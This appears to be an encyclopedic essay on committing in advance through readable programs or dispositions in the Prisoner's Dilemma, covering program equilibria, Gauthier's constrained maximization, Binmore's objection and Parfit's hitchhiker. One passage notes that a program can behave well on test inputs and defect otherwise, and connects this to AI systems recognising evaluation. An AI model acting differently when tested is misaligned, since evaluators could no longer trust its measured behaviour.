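# Committing in advance to cooperate or defect when the opponent may read your program

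## Choosing a program before an opponent who may read it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the standard version, the players choose once, and neither knows what the other is choosing. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have also studied a variant in which each player fixes how it will act before the game begins, either by forming a settled disposition or by handing over a computer program that will move for it. The opponent may get to inspect that disposition or program first. Whether committing in advance gives anyone a reason to cooperate depends largely on who can inspect whom.

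Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, researchers at the Rand Corporation, came up with the game in 1950. Albert Tucker, a mathematician, added the story of two arrested accomplices, each of whom can go free by confessing against the other. A homelier story, about caps, comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Bill owns a blue cap and Rose a red one, and each likes the other's colour better. Each must either give their cap to the other or keep it. Suppose that each values their own cap at 1 and the other's cap at 3, that the value of two caps is the sum of the two, and that gains and losses count from where Bill and Rose started. The payoffs are then as follows, with Bill's first in each cell:

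| | Rose cooperates (gives her cap) | Rose defects (keeps it) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill cooperates (gives his cap)** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Bill defects (keeps it)** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists label each payoff with a letter. T (temptation) is 3, for defecting against a cooperator; R (reward) is 2, for mutual cooperation; P (punishment) is 0, for mutual defection; and S (sucker) is −1, for cooperating against a defector. Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a Prisoner's Dilemma. The exact values matter when a player has to weigh probabilities, such as the probability that its opponent has read its program.

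With these numbers, cooperating always lowers the cooperator's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3. For example, if Rose gives her cap, Bill gets 2 by giving his and 3 by keeping it. If she keeps hers, he gets −1 by giving and 0 by keeping.

The payoffs represent everything the players care about, selfish or not. If Bill would enjoy seeing Rose in a blue cap, his payoffs already include that enjoyment, and if he enjoyed it enough, the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who objects that a decent person would just cooperate is therefore describing a player in a different game, which leaves the original puzzle unsolved.

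A *best response* is an action that earns a player the most, given what the other player does. Defecting is Bill's best response to both cooperation (3 rather than 2) and defection (0 rather than −1). An action *strictly dominates* another if it earns strictly more whatever the other player does, so defection strictly dominates cooperation for Bill and, by symmetry, for Rose. Bill can see that defecting is better for him by knowing only his own payoffs, even if he doesn't know what Rose wants or whether she is rational.

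A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions in which neither player could gain by changing its action alone. The only one in the table is mutual defection, because a player who cooperates can gain 1 by defecting instead, whatever the other player does. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 2 each, to the equilibrium, which gives them 0.

The dominance argument compares Bill's two actions while holding Rose's action fixed, which assumes that her choice doesn't depend on his. If Rose's choice always matched Bill's, the relevant comparison would be between his payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection.

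One well-known way to connect the two players' choices is to have them play more than once. A player who will meet the same opponent again can answer today's defection by defecting tomorrow, and this threat can support cooperation, at least when the players do not know which round is the last. In their experiment, Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row, and the colleagues did not defect throughout. John Nash, commenting on a draft of their report, pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single round. Repeated play has an enormous literature and does not require players to inspect each other's programs, so the rest of this discussion leaves it out. In a single round, players cannot threaten to defect later, so any reason to cooperate has to come from something else.

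### Actions, dispositions and programs

Arguments about commitment often switch between choosing an action, choosing a disposition and choosing a program, but a claim that is true of one may not be true of another.

An *action* is what the table lists: giving the cap or keeping it. Bill picks it at the moment of play.

A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances. Bill might be the sort of person who gives when he thinks the other person will give, and keeps otherwise. Dispositions last beyond a single occasion and tend to show in someone's history or manner, so other people can sometimes detect them. It is less clear whether Bill can acquire one at will, or whether it would last once Rose's cap is already in the post and keeping his own would get him 3 instead of 2.

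That last worry is even stronger for a mere intention. Bill can announce that he intends to give his cap to anyone who will give theirs, but why should the other player expect him to carry out that intention if he would benefit by ignoring it? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises this question about intentions in general. *Commitment* here means fixing in advance how one will act, so that one cannot revise the choice when the time comes. An intention does not do this, and a disposition does so only to the extent that it holds up under temptation.

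A *program* is by construction much closer to being a commitment. It is a set of instructions that takes in some information about the opponent and returns an action, and it runs without further input from its author. The author must also be unable to swap it at the last second. The philosopher Peter Danielson treats the players themselves as programs. For him, a conditional strategy is an algorithm that defines a kind of player, and the interesting task is to design players that do well against many different opponents. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) also count company bylaws, governmental constitutions and the weights of an AI model as programs, since each can determine an action and another party could in principle inspect it.

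In a *program game*, Bill submits a program *b* and Rose submits a program *r*. Bill's action is the output of *b* when it runs on *r*, and Rose's action is the output of *r* when it runs on *b*. The payoffs come from the same table as before. Players keep all their original options, because "always cooperate" and "always defect" are programs that ignore their input.

The dominance argument, however, no longer always holds. Suppose Bill is choosing between "always cooperate" and "always defect". If Rose's program makes the same move against both, "always defect" earns him 1 more, as in the original game. But if her program cooperates with the first and defects against the second, Bill gets 2 from "always cooperate" and 0 from "always defect", because changing his program changes both the row and the column of the table. To study whether two self-interested players would ever submit programs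 that lead to cooperation, theorists use the notion of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one.

### What a conditional strategy needs to know

The commitment "I'll cooperate if you will" can resolve the dilemma only if information travels in both directions, and each direction is needed for a different reason.

Bill's program needs information about Rose to act conditionally. A deterministic program that receives the same input whether Rose will cooperate or defect will return the same action in both cases, even if its text contains conditions. Duclaux and colleagues make the general point that when programs receive no information about their opponents, choosing a program reduces to choosing an action in the original game.

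Bill's program can influence Rose only if she has information about it. She may have correct beliefs about Bill, but if she would have believed and done the same things whatever program he submitted, his choice of program cannot have affected her. A conditional program that nobody can see may protect Bill from giving his cap to someone who keeps hers, but it gives Rose no new reason to give him her cap.

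An example from David Hume, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry works through as a game, shows how cooperation can fail when the second player sees the first player's move but is not bound to a response. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on different days. The first can help the second today, and the second can return the help tomorrow. The second farmer has perfect information about the first farmer's action, and so can follow any of four rules: help regardless, refuse regardless, copy the first farmer, or do the opposite. With the payoffs above, a first farmer who knew that the second was bound to copy would help, because helping would yield 2 and refusing 0. But the second farmer is not bound, and after receiving help gets 3 by refusing to return it and only 2 by returning it. The first farmer foresees this and refuses, and in Hume's telling both lose their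 harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security."

In this game neither farmer has a dominant strategy any longer, but the only equilibrium is still the one where the first farmer refuses and the second refuses whatever the first does. So removing the dominant strategies is not enough to produce cooperation. The first farmer also needs to see the rule that the second will follow tomorrow, and to have some assurance that the rule will still be in force when the second would do better to break it.

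A logical problem also arises when both players want to condition their action on the other's. If Bill's rule is "do the same as Rose" and Rose's is "do the opposite of Bill", no pair of actions satisfies both. If both rules say "do the same as the other", mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy them, and the rules don't determine which one happens. Nigel Howard, probably the first to study such strategies systematically, avoided the problem with a strict hierarchy of games, in which one player at a time gains the ability to condition on the moves available to the other at the level below.

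The same difficulty arises in practice when two programs each run the other to predict its action, because they can loop forever and never move. Duclaux and colleagues therefore allow only programs that are certain to stop and return an action against every permitted opponent. A rule such as "I will if you will" is at best the outline of a program until someone specifies how it determines what the opponent will do.

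### Four cases of inspection

*Inspection* means reading the opponent's program or disposition before acting. Either player may inspect alone, both may, or neither may, which gives four cases.

| Who reads | Can the player's program respond to the opponent's? | Can the opponent's program respond to the player's? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | No | No | Two strangers post their caps to each other on the same morning |
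| Only the player | Yes | No | A customer has read a shop's returns policy, and the shop knows nothing about the customer |
| Only the opponent | No | Yes | A buyer has got hold of the seller's written instructions to her agent, and the seller has no such paper from the buyer |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Two clubs with published rulebooks consider lending each other equipment |

Players often won't know which case they are in when they choose their programs, though the table assumes they do. The seller may not realise that her instructions have leaked, in which case she has had no chance to write them with a reader in mind.

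Real inspection is also usually partial. The moral philosopher David Gauthier called players *transparent* if others can see their intentions completely. Human beings are at most translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than by chance but not with certainty. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, since they often have to deliberate in public before they act. For AI systems, Duclaux and colleagues mention two kinds of partial access. Someone may be able to question a model without seeing its weights, or may know little more than its model family.

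### Three questions and four views

The first question is whether a player can rationally commit in advance to a strategy that depends on what its opponent knows. As the table shows, when the time comes to act and the opponent's action no longer depends on anything the player does, defecting raises the player's payoff by 1. The player is therefore committing to something it will later have a reason not to do. The other two questions are what access to the opponent's code changes and when defection remains the best choice.

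There are four competing views. The first is that a player should defect unless the opponent can inspect its program and respond to what it finds, since otherwise cooperating lowers the player's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. The second, which Gauthier made famous, is that a player does well to become a conditional cooperator, someone who cooperates only with those they find will do the same, provided that people can read one another well enough. The third, whose modern form dates to 2004 work by the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, is that players should commit through programs that read each other, because mutual cooperation can then be an equilibrium. The fourth is that a player may have reason to cooperate even without prior commitment, because an opponent who thinks in much the same way will probably make the same choice.

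Unlike the others, the fourth view doesn't require anyone to read anything. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes the extreme case, in which the accomplice is an exact replica of the player and the only possible outcomes seem to be mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The standard reply is that the player's choice does not cause the replica's, so defecting still earns more whatever the replica does. If the fourth view withstands that reply, it could recommend cooperation even to two strangers who post their caps on the same morning.

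## The case for defecting unless the opponent can inspect you

A commitment changes what other people do only if they find out about it. The economist Thomas Schelling made this point about threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In one of his examples, a gunman with six bullets is holding up twenty men. They might get him to surrender by threatening to rush him, as long as they also promise to spare his life. But the threat can't influence him if he understands only a foreign language, because they can't communicate it.

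The same goes for commitments that involve no threat. In an earlier article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), Schelling describes a man to whom a house is worth $20,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who sees the bet must therefore take $16,000 or lose the sale. A seller who doesn't know about the bet will hold out for more, and the buyer will have gained nothing from what Schelling calls "a needless surrender of flexibility".

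The buyer's commitment is unconditional, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma an unconditional commitment doesn't help even when the other player sees it. Rose does better by keeping her cap whether Bill commits to giving his or to keeping it. To give her a reason to cooperate, Bill has to commit to giving his cap if she gives hers and keeping it if she doesn't.

Only half of that commitment is hard to believe. Schelling distinguishes a threat, which one would rather not carry out when the time comes, from a warning, which only points out what one would have reason to do anyway. Bill's commitment to keep his cap from a defector is a warning, since he would keep it in any case. Rose needs to see the other half, his promise to give his cap to someone who is giving hers, because keeping that promise leaves him 1 worse off. She has to make him a promise of the same kind. For a game with this structure,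 Schelling concludes that when the players choose simultaneously "only a pair of promises can be effective". If they move in turn, a promise from the second player is enough, provided it depends on the first player's move.

The orthodox advice is therefore for Bill to defect unless his opponent can inspect him. If she can't find out what he has committed to, his promise to cooperate can't affect her choice, and keeping it would only lower his payoff.

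### Deviations the opponent cannot detect

An opponent may know only some things about Bill's program, and whether the advice changes depends on how much she knows. Schelling observed that nobody can enforce an agreement if nobody can detect a breach, even if any detected breach would certainly be punished severely. Duclaux and colleagues prove a related result for program games.

In this model, a program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its full text. The belief assigns a probability to each program the opponent might have submitted, and the opponent's actual submission determines which belief the program receives. The program learns nothing if every submission produces the same belief, and it learns everything if each submission produces certainty about itself. Most of the interesting cases lie between these extremes.

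An undetectable deviation is a change in what a player's program does that leaves everything the opponent observes unchanged. Bill *has undetectable deviations*, in the theorem's sense, if for every program he might submit, every input it might receive and every action he might want it to take, some permitted program takes that action on that input and Rose's program receives the same belief about it as about the original.

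Suppose, for example, that Rose can see only how long Bill's program is. If Bill can always pad a program that defects, or one that cooperates, to whatever length he likes, then he has undetectable deviations, and Rose can't tell from the length whether he will give her his cap.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that each player chooses one program or action without randomizing.) To prove it, suppose Bill's program *b* and Rose's program *r* form a program equilibrium in which *b* takes action *x* and *r* takes action *y*. Call the input Bill's program receives *m*.

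1. Pick an action that is a best response to *y* for Bill. Because he has undetectable deviations, he could submit a program *b′* that takes this action on input *m* and looks the same as *b* to Rose's program.
2. If Bill swaps *b* for *b′*, Rose's program receives the same input as before, so it still plays *y*.
3. Rose hasn't changed her program, so Bill's program still receives *m*, and *b′* plays the best response.
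4. The swap therefore gets Bill the most that he can earn against *y*. But *b* and *r* form an equilibrium, so no swap earns him more than *b* already does. It follows that *x* was a best response to *y* all along.
5. The same argument for Rose shows that *y* is a best response to *x*. The two actions therefore form a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The other half of the theorem is easier to prove. Given any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game, suppose each player submits a program that plays their equilibrium action whatever the input. If one player submits a different program, the other's program still plays the same action, so only the deviating player's action can change. That change can't benefit them, because the original actions were a Nash equilibrium.

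The original Prisoner's Dilemma has one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection, so both programs defect. If both programs cooperated, Bill could replace his with a look-alike that defects and get 3 instead of 2, and Rose could do the same.

The theorem requires a look-alike for every program and every input, but a single look-alike is enough to stop a particular pair of cooperating programs from being an equilibrium, if that look-alike defects on the input it will actually receive. Two programs that cooperate with each other form an equilibrium exactly when each defects against every program that the other player could have submitted and that would defect against it. A player who switches to a program that defects while the opponent's program still cooperates earns 3, and any other deviation earns at most 2.

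So the information matters only if it separates cooperators from defectors, however much of it there is. Duclaux and colleagues compare this with the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 principle that an extra signal can improve a contract only if it adds to what the outcome already reveals about the worker's action. They also derive a limit on how finely Rose can tell Bill's programs apart while he still has undetectable deviations. Every group of programs that look alike to her must contain at least one that cooperates on a given input and one that defects. If Bill has ten permitted programs, she can therefore sort them into at most five groups. When she can read the full text, each program is in its own group, so the condition fails.

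Testing a program is different from reading it. Suppose Rose can run Bill's program on test inputs and watch what it does. Bill can submit a program that behaves perfectly on those inputs and defects on all others. Her tests can therefore deter him only if his program can't distinguish the real game's input from a test. Duclaux and colleagues connect this to the worry that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

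The theorem doesn't cover players who choose their programs at random. If Rose randomises, Bill's program may receive any of several inputs, but the definition guarantees him a look-alike for only one input at a time. A look-alike that defects on the first input might cooperate on the second. The argument extends to random choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma if every program has a look-alike that defects on all inputs. Bill can then replace each program in his mixture with such a look-alike, and Rose's program will behave as before. This condition is easy to meet when Rose sees nothing, because "always defect" then looks like every other program.

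### When only one player can read

When Rose and Bill choose simultaneously, cooperation requires more than Rose being able to read Bill's program. She can reward him for cooperating, but that isn't enough if he can't read hers.

Rose has undetectable deviations in this case, because nothing she submits changes what Bill's program receives. Bill has none, but steps 1 to 4 of the proof use only one player's undetectable deviations. Applied to Rose instead of Bill, they show that in any pure equilibrium her program plays a best response to Bill's action, so it defects. If Bill's program cooperates when hers defects, he gets −1. If he submits "always defect" instead, he gets 0 or 3, depending on how Rose's program reacts, so his program defects too.

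The table below shows where the hoped-for cooperation breaks down. Bill's program has no information about Rose's, so it can only cooperate or defect. If Rose's program responds only to whether Bill's cooperates or defects, it can follow any of four rules. Each cell lists Bill's payoff first.

| Rose's program | Bill's program cooperates | Bill's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
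| Always defects | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Does the same as Bill's | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Does the opposite of Bill's | −1, 3 | 3, −1 |

If Bill knew that Rose had submitted the copying program, he would cooperate. But if his program is going to cooperate, Rose does better with "always defect", which gets her 3, and Bill can't see which program she submitted. The only cell that neither player wants to leave is the one where her program always defects and his defects too.

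Hume's second farmer, who could also see what the other player did, failed to win cooperation because he had made no commitment. Rose has made one, since she can't change her program after submitting it, and it could even be a commitment to return any favour she receives. She still fails to win Bill's cooperation, because he doesn't know what she has committed to.

Rose also gains nothing from reading Bill's program, because she will defect whatever she finds there. Her access could help either of them only if Bill knew how she was going to use it. If she published her program before he chose his, for example, he could see that she had committed to copying him, and he would cooperate. But then each of them would be able to read the other's program.

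If instead Bill can read Rose's program and she can't read his, the same argument with the names swapped again leads to mutual defection.

### Binmore's objection

Game theorists often hear the suggestion that a rational person would choose to be cooperative by disposition, and would then do well because other people could tell. The economist Ken Binmore, who has long opposed this idea, reports in *Why do people cooperate?* (2006) that game theorists call it the Transparent Disposition Fallacy. He traces it through David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* and the economist Robert Frank's *Passions within Reason* back to Charles Darwin, who considered at length whether facial expressions reliably reveal what people will do, and concluded that they do not.

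The objection is that no one has shown cooperation to be rational in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whether or not the players can see each other's dispositions. If they can, Bill's choice of disposition affects what Rose does. The original payoff table doesn't allow for that effect, so any cooperation that results is cooperation in a different game. If they can't, nothing has changed, and defection still strictly dominates.

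In the dilemma's two branches, the programs learn either everything about each other or nothing. This leaves out the cases in between, some of which Duclaux and colleagues explored in simulations. Partial information can make no difference to Bill's situation, as when Rose sees only the length of his program, or it can be enough for her to detect every program that would defect against hers.

The obvious reply to Binmore is that some players are in the larger game. Schelling treated moves that change a game as an ordinary part of strategy, and he listed altering the payoffs, the order of choices and what the players know. Suppose that Bill and Rose each leave a deposit worth 2 with a friend, who will return it unless the depositor receives a cap and gives none. Keeping one's cap when the other player gives theirs now yields 1 instead of 3, so mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium. Bill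 and Rose should leave the deposits if they can, even though Binmore could fairly point out that the game is then no longer a Prisoner's Dilemma. Submitting readable programs also changes the game, so an analysis of the original table doesn't apply to players who have that option.

The larger game doesn't require a new account of rationality either. Each player submits the program that does best against the other's, and the usual definition of equilibrium applies. Someone who agrees with Binmore about the Prisoner's Dilemma can therefore accept everything theorists have proved about program games.

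His objection still counts against anyone who applies results from the larger game to the smaller one. Bill would benefit from a visibly cooperative character, but that is no reason for him to cooperate when Rose can't see his character. It is a question of fact whether human dispositions are fixed and visible enough to put people in the larger game. Binmore remarks that one has only to open a newspaper to find accounts of successful deceit. Those accounts are enough to refute perfect transparency, but they are poor evidence of how often people see through a liar, since lies that fail at once seldom make the news.

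Binmore has better evidence about what people do when they can't commit themselves visibly. Slightly more than half of experimental subjects cooperate the first time they play the Prisoner's Dilemma. He thinks the game triggers habits that suit everyday life, where people deal with each other repeatedly. After about ten trials, play is close to mutual defection. He also cites two surveys of experiments on contributing to a public good, a many-player relative of the dilemma. About 90 percent of subjects ended up contributing nothing, even though each trial could be against new opponents. This fits the orthodox view that cooperation fades once people have learned what the game rewards. But the subjects had no readable programs to submit, so the results are not evidence about what they would do if they had.

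Even in the larger game, inspection alone doesn't give anyone a reason to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much the programs learn about each other. If Rose has submitted "always defect", Bill can't get more than 0, no matter how readable his program is. He gains from cooperating only if her program responds to what it reads.

### What the advice takes for granted

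The advice to defect if the opponent can't read your program holds for a single round, where nobody can respond to a defection later. But Schelling notes that people can sometimes get the benefits of a continuing relationship within a single deal by dividing it into small steps. Two farmers exchanging grain for wool might hand over one sack at a time, so that neither ever has much to gain by walking off, though caps are harder to divide this way.

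The advice also assumes that the players' choices are independent. The proof holds Rose's program fixed when Bill swaps one program for another. That seems right if she chose hers for her own reasons, but less obviously right if she is a near copy of Bill considering the same swap. Binmore (2015), in *Why all the fuss?*, recalls his mother's rebuke for naughty behaviour: "Suppose everybody behaved like that?" On the orthodox view, her question matters only if the child's behaviour affects everybody else's. Defenders of cooperation without prior commitment argue that the connection need not be causal.

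Finally, the case for defecting assumes that nobody will read the program later and treat its author differently as a result. The payoff of 3 for defecting against a cooperator leaves out whatever Bill might lose with his next opponent. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a private motorist because it has a reputation to maintain for later accidents. Reputation can secure a commitment only if people learn both what the company said it would do and what it did. If Bill's program and his action both stay secret for good, he has no reputation to protect.

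## The case for becoming a conditional cooperator

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contains the best-known argument that a self-interested person should become a conditional cooperator. Gauthier wanted to show that people can have reason to keep a fair agreement even when they would gain by breaking it. He argues first that a disposition to cooperate with other cooperators benefits the person who has it, provided that people can judge one another's dispositions well enough. He then argues that it is rational to act on that disposition, though critics have disputed both claims.

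The argument compares two dispositions. A *straightforward maximizer* picks the action with the highest expected payoff each time, so she always defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A *constrained maximizer* cooperates with people she believes share her disposition, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

A constrained maximizer is often unsure what the other player will do, so, as Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, she estimates how likely the other player is to cooperate, and cooperates if she expects to get more by doing so than from mutual defection. Suppose Bill thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Rose will give her cap. His expected payoff is 0.8 if he gives his own (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1) and 1.8 if he keeps it (0.6 × 3). If he is a straightforward maximizer, he keeps his cap because 1.8 is more than 0.8. If he is a constrained maximizer,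 he gives it because 0.8 is more than the 0 he would get from mutual defection. With these payoffs, a constrained maximizer gives his cap whenever he puts the chance above one third.

Whether this disposition benefits the person who has it depends on how well others can detect it. Besides transparent and translucent people, Gauthier considers *opaque* ones, whose dispositions others can't detect at all.

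Suppose first that everyone is transparent and that Bill has to choose his disposition before he meets anyone. If he becomes a straightforward maximizer, constrained maximizers will see what he is and defect, and other straightforward maximizers will defect anyway, so he always gets 0. If he becomes a constrained maximizer, he gets 2 from each constrained maximizer he meets and 0 from everyone else. If *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, his expected payoff is 2*r*, which is more than 0 whenever the population contains any of them. McClennen (1988), in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, attributes the benefit to the opportunities that the disposition brings. Bill could always do better in a given encounter by keeping his cap, but Rose would not have offered him hers if he were the sort of person to do that.

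If everyone is opaque, Bill's disposition can't affect how anyone treats him. If a share *x* of the people he meets will give their caps, his expected payoff per meeting is 3*x* − 1 if he gives his own and 3*x* if he keeps it. Exercising constraint therefore leaves him 1 worse off each time, so the orthodox advice to defect still holds.

Even for transparent people, the argument shows only that constrained maximization is better than straightforward maximization. Mintoff points out that Bill may have other options. For instance, if some people give their caps to everyone, he would do even better by cooperating with constrained maximizers and keeping his cap when he meets people who give unconditionally.

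### Gauthier's condition for translucent people

Real people are translucent at best, so Gauthier needs to show that constraint can be beneficial even when people misread each other. He scales the payoffs so that exploiting a cooperator gives 1, mutual cooperation gives *u″*, mutual defection gives *u′* and cooperating against a defector gives 0. The result also depends on the share *r* of constrained maximizers and on two probabilities. The first, *p*, is the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. The second, *q\**, is the chance that a constrained maximizer fails to recognise a straightforward maximizer who recognises her, and is exploited. The condition for constraint to be beneficial follows in five steps.

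1. A constrained maximizer meets another one with probability *r*. With probability *p* they cooperate and each gets *u″*. Otherwise both defect and get *u′*.
2. She meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*. With probability *q\** he exploits her and she gets 0. Otherwise both defect and she gets *u′*.
3. Her expected payoff is therefore *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*q\*u′*.
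4. A straightforward maximizer gets 1 when he meets and exploits a constrained maximizer, which happens with probability *rq\**, and *u′* the rest of the time. His expected payoff is *u′* + *rq\**(1 − *u′*).
5. Constraint pays if the payoff in step 3 is higher than the one in step 4, so if *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) > *rq\**(1 − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*q\*u′*. Dividing both sides by *rq\**(*u″* − *u′*) gives the condition:

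*p*/*q\** > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)]

The left side compares how often cooperators recognise each other with how often exploiters fool them. The first term on the right compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating with them, both measured from mutual defection. The second term grows as constrained maximizers become rarer, because each then meets more people who might exploit her.

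If *u′* = 1/3, *u″* = 2/3 and *r* = 1/2, the first term is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2 and the second is (1/6)/(1/6) = 1, so *p*/*q\** has to exceed 3. If two constrained maximizers recognize each other 90 percent of the time, the condition holds only if straightforward maximizers exploit them less than 30 percent of the time.

The caps game favours constraint a little more. Its payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 become 1, 3/4, 1/4 and 0 on Gauthier's scale, and the condition simplifies to *p*/*q\** > 1 + 1/(2*r*).

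| Share of constrained maximizers | Ratio *p*/*q\** to exceed if *u′* = 1/3 and *u″* = 2/3 | Ratio *p*/*q\** to exceed in the caps game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 11 | 6 |
| 1 in 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1 in 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 9 in 10 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

Since *p* can't be more than 1, a small minority of constrained maximizers must almost never trust an exploiter. But they don't have to be good at recognizing each other. In the caps game, with half the population constrained, a *p* of 0.3 is enough if *q\** is below 0.15. Someone who trusts only when the signs are very clear will miss many chances to cooperate but may still come out ahead.

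The model uses one number, *q\**, both for the chance that Bill is exploited if he is a constrained maximizer and for the chance that he exploits others if he isn't. These chances depend on different skills. A good judge of character who also lies well would often exploit others and rarely be exploited, so constraint may not be in his interest even if it is in most people's. Darwall (1986), in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, makes a similar point about people who can get away with merely seeming constrained. The model also omits the case where one constrained maximizer recognises another but isn't recognised in return, and so gives a cap without receiving one. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refines the argument by allowing for accidental exploitation.

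### Two cooperators waiting for each other

The derivation assumes that two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will cooperate. Mintoff argues that this doesn't follow from Gauthier's definition. If Bill and Rose each cooperate only when they expect the other to, they are like two players who each follow the rule "do the same as the other". Even if each knows the other's rule, both may hold back, waiting for a sign that the other will cooperate.

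One could instead define a constrained maximizer as someone who cooperates with exactly those people she believes to be constrained maximizers. Bill and Rose would then cooperate as soon as they recognised each other. But this definition is circular, so nobody could use it to identify a constrained maximizer without already knowing what one is.

The philosopher Richmond Campbell tried to break the circle by having players look for a different property, a readiness to return cooperation after seeing the other player move first. Mintoff's counterexample is a person who is trustworthy but not trusting. She would always return a favour, so she has the property, but when both players move at once she fears exploitation and defects. Someone who followed Campbell's rule would cooperate with her while knowing she would defect, which is what Gauthier meant constrained maximizers to avoid.

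This looks to me like a gap in the definition rather than a fatal flaw in the idea, since people do manage to cooperate with others they trust. But Gauthier's account doesn't explain how.

### Are other people's dispositions fixed?

Bill's calculation assumes that *r* is already settled and that he can look it up before choosing, which is false if Rose is choosing her disposition at the same time and for the same reasons. Gauthier himself distinguishes *parametric* choice, in which a person treats everyone else's behaviour as fixed, from *strategic* choice, in which each person's choice depends on what they expect from the others. Mintoff finds it inconsistent to treat the choice between cooperating and defecting as strategic but the choice of a disposition as parametric, when the same people make both choices.

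Suppose that *p* is 0.9 and *q\** is 0.3 in the caps game. Bill's and Rose's expected payoffs then depend on their dispositions as follows, with Bill's first.

| | Rose is a constrained maximizer | Rose is a straightforward maximizer |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill is a constrained maximizer** | 1.8, 1.8 | −0.3, 0.9 |
| **Bill is a straightforward maximizer** | 0.9, −0.3 | 0, 0 |

Bill and Rose each do best by having the same disposition as the other, so there are two pure equilibria, one in which both are constrained and one in which neither is. Constraint is worth it for either of them only if they think there is more than a one in four chance that the other has chosen it. Both would prefer the equilibrium with constraint, but the payoffs alone aren't a reason for either to expect it.

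Franssen concludes that Gauthier's argument fits a single rational person who joins a population of simple rule-followers. He finds that two rational people facing each other will both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions. The difficulty is milder if everyone is transparent (*p* = 1 and *q\** = 0). Bill then risks nothing by becoming a constrained maximizer, since the worst he can get is 0, but he still has no guarantee that Rose will do the same.

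Gauthier could reply that nobody actually needs to choose a disposition, because he describes the choice as a heuristic device for showing which disposition is rational to *have*. It then wouldn't matter what kind of choice it would be. Mintoff answers that whether a disposition is worth having also depends on the dispositions of others, so the same problem comes back. He thinks the argument can be repaired, but Bill has to derive his expectations about Rose from what it would be rational for her to do, instead of starting with a fixed probability.

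Sobel (1993), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, also asks what happens if other people's dispositions depend on one's own, and he adds a difficulty for larger groups. In his three-person dilemma, two players are constrained maximizers, and everyone knows that the third, Level, is a straightforward maximizer who will defect. Row, one of the constrained players, can still expect 3 if he and his constrained partner cooperate, compared with 2 if all three defect. If Row became a straightforward maximizer, his partner would stop cooperating too, so Row does better by staying constrained. Level, however, would not gain from becoming constrained, because he can defect openly and still benefit from the other two players' cooperation. The example contradicts Gauthier's claim that cooperative arrangements collapse unless they exclude straightforward maximizers. It depends on having more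 than two players, since a known defector in a two-person dilemma has no cooperation between others to benefit from.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

Only one of the two people needs to be readable in another well-known case, now called Parfit's hitchhiker. In Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a man's car breaks down at night in the desert, and a stranger in the only other car for miles stops beside him. He promises her a large reward if she drives him home. He can pay only when they get there, and by then he will have nothing to gain by paying. He always does what is best for himself and is a hopeless liar, so the stranger sees that he won't pay and drives on.

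The payoffs of the caps game fit this story well enough. Bill is the stranded man and Rose is the driver. If Rose drives on, both get 0. If she takes him home and he pays, both get 2. If she takes him home and he doesn't pay, he gets 3 and she gets −1. Bill would be much better off if he were the sort of person who pays and Rose could see that.

When Rose and Bill chose simultaneously, it wasn't enough for her to be able to read him, because she would still have kept her cap after learning that he would give his. In the desert, once she knows that he will pay, she gets 2 by driving him home and 0 by leaving him. So Bill doesn't need to read her disposition, and only his promise needs backing up. Schelling said the same of any exchange in which one side moves first.

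The example also avoids the problem of two people waiting for each other, and Bill doesn't have to guess what share of drivers are constrained. The remaining question is the one that troubles critics most.

### Why pay once you are home?

Suppose Rose judges that Bill will pay, and drives him home. Bill has now been rescued whether or not he pays, and paying would lower his payoff from 3 to 2. MacIntosh (1989), in *Two Gauthiers?*, argues that the reasoning that led Bill to adopt the disposition now gives him reason to drop it. He had reason to become constrained in the desert because it would get him more, but once home he would get more by becoming a straightforward maximizer again and keeping his money.

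Gauthier answers that if a fully rational person's disposition is rational, so are the choices she makes from it. Darwall calls this the Inheritance Principle. If it was rational for Bill to become someone who pays, it is rational for him to pay.

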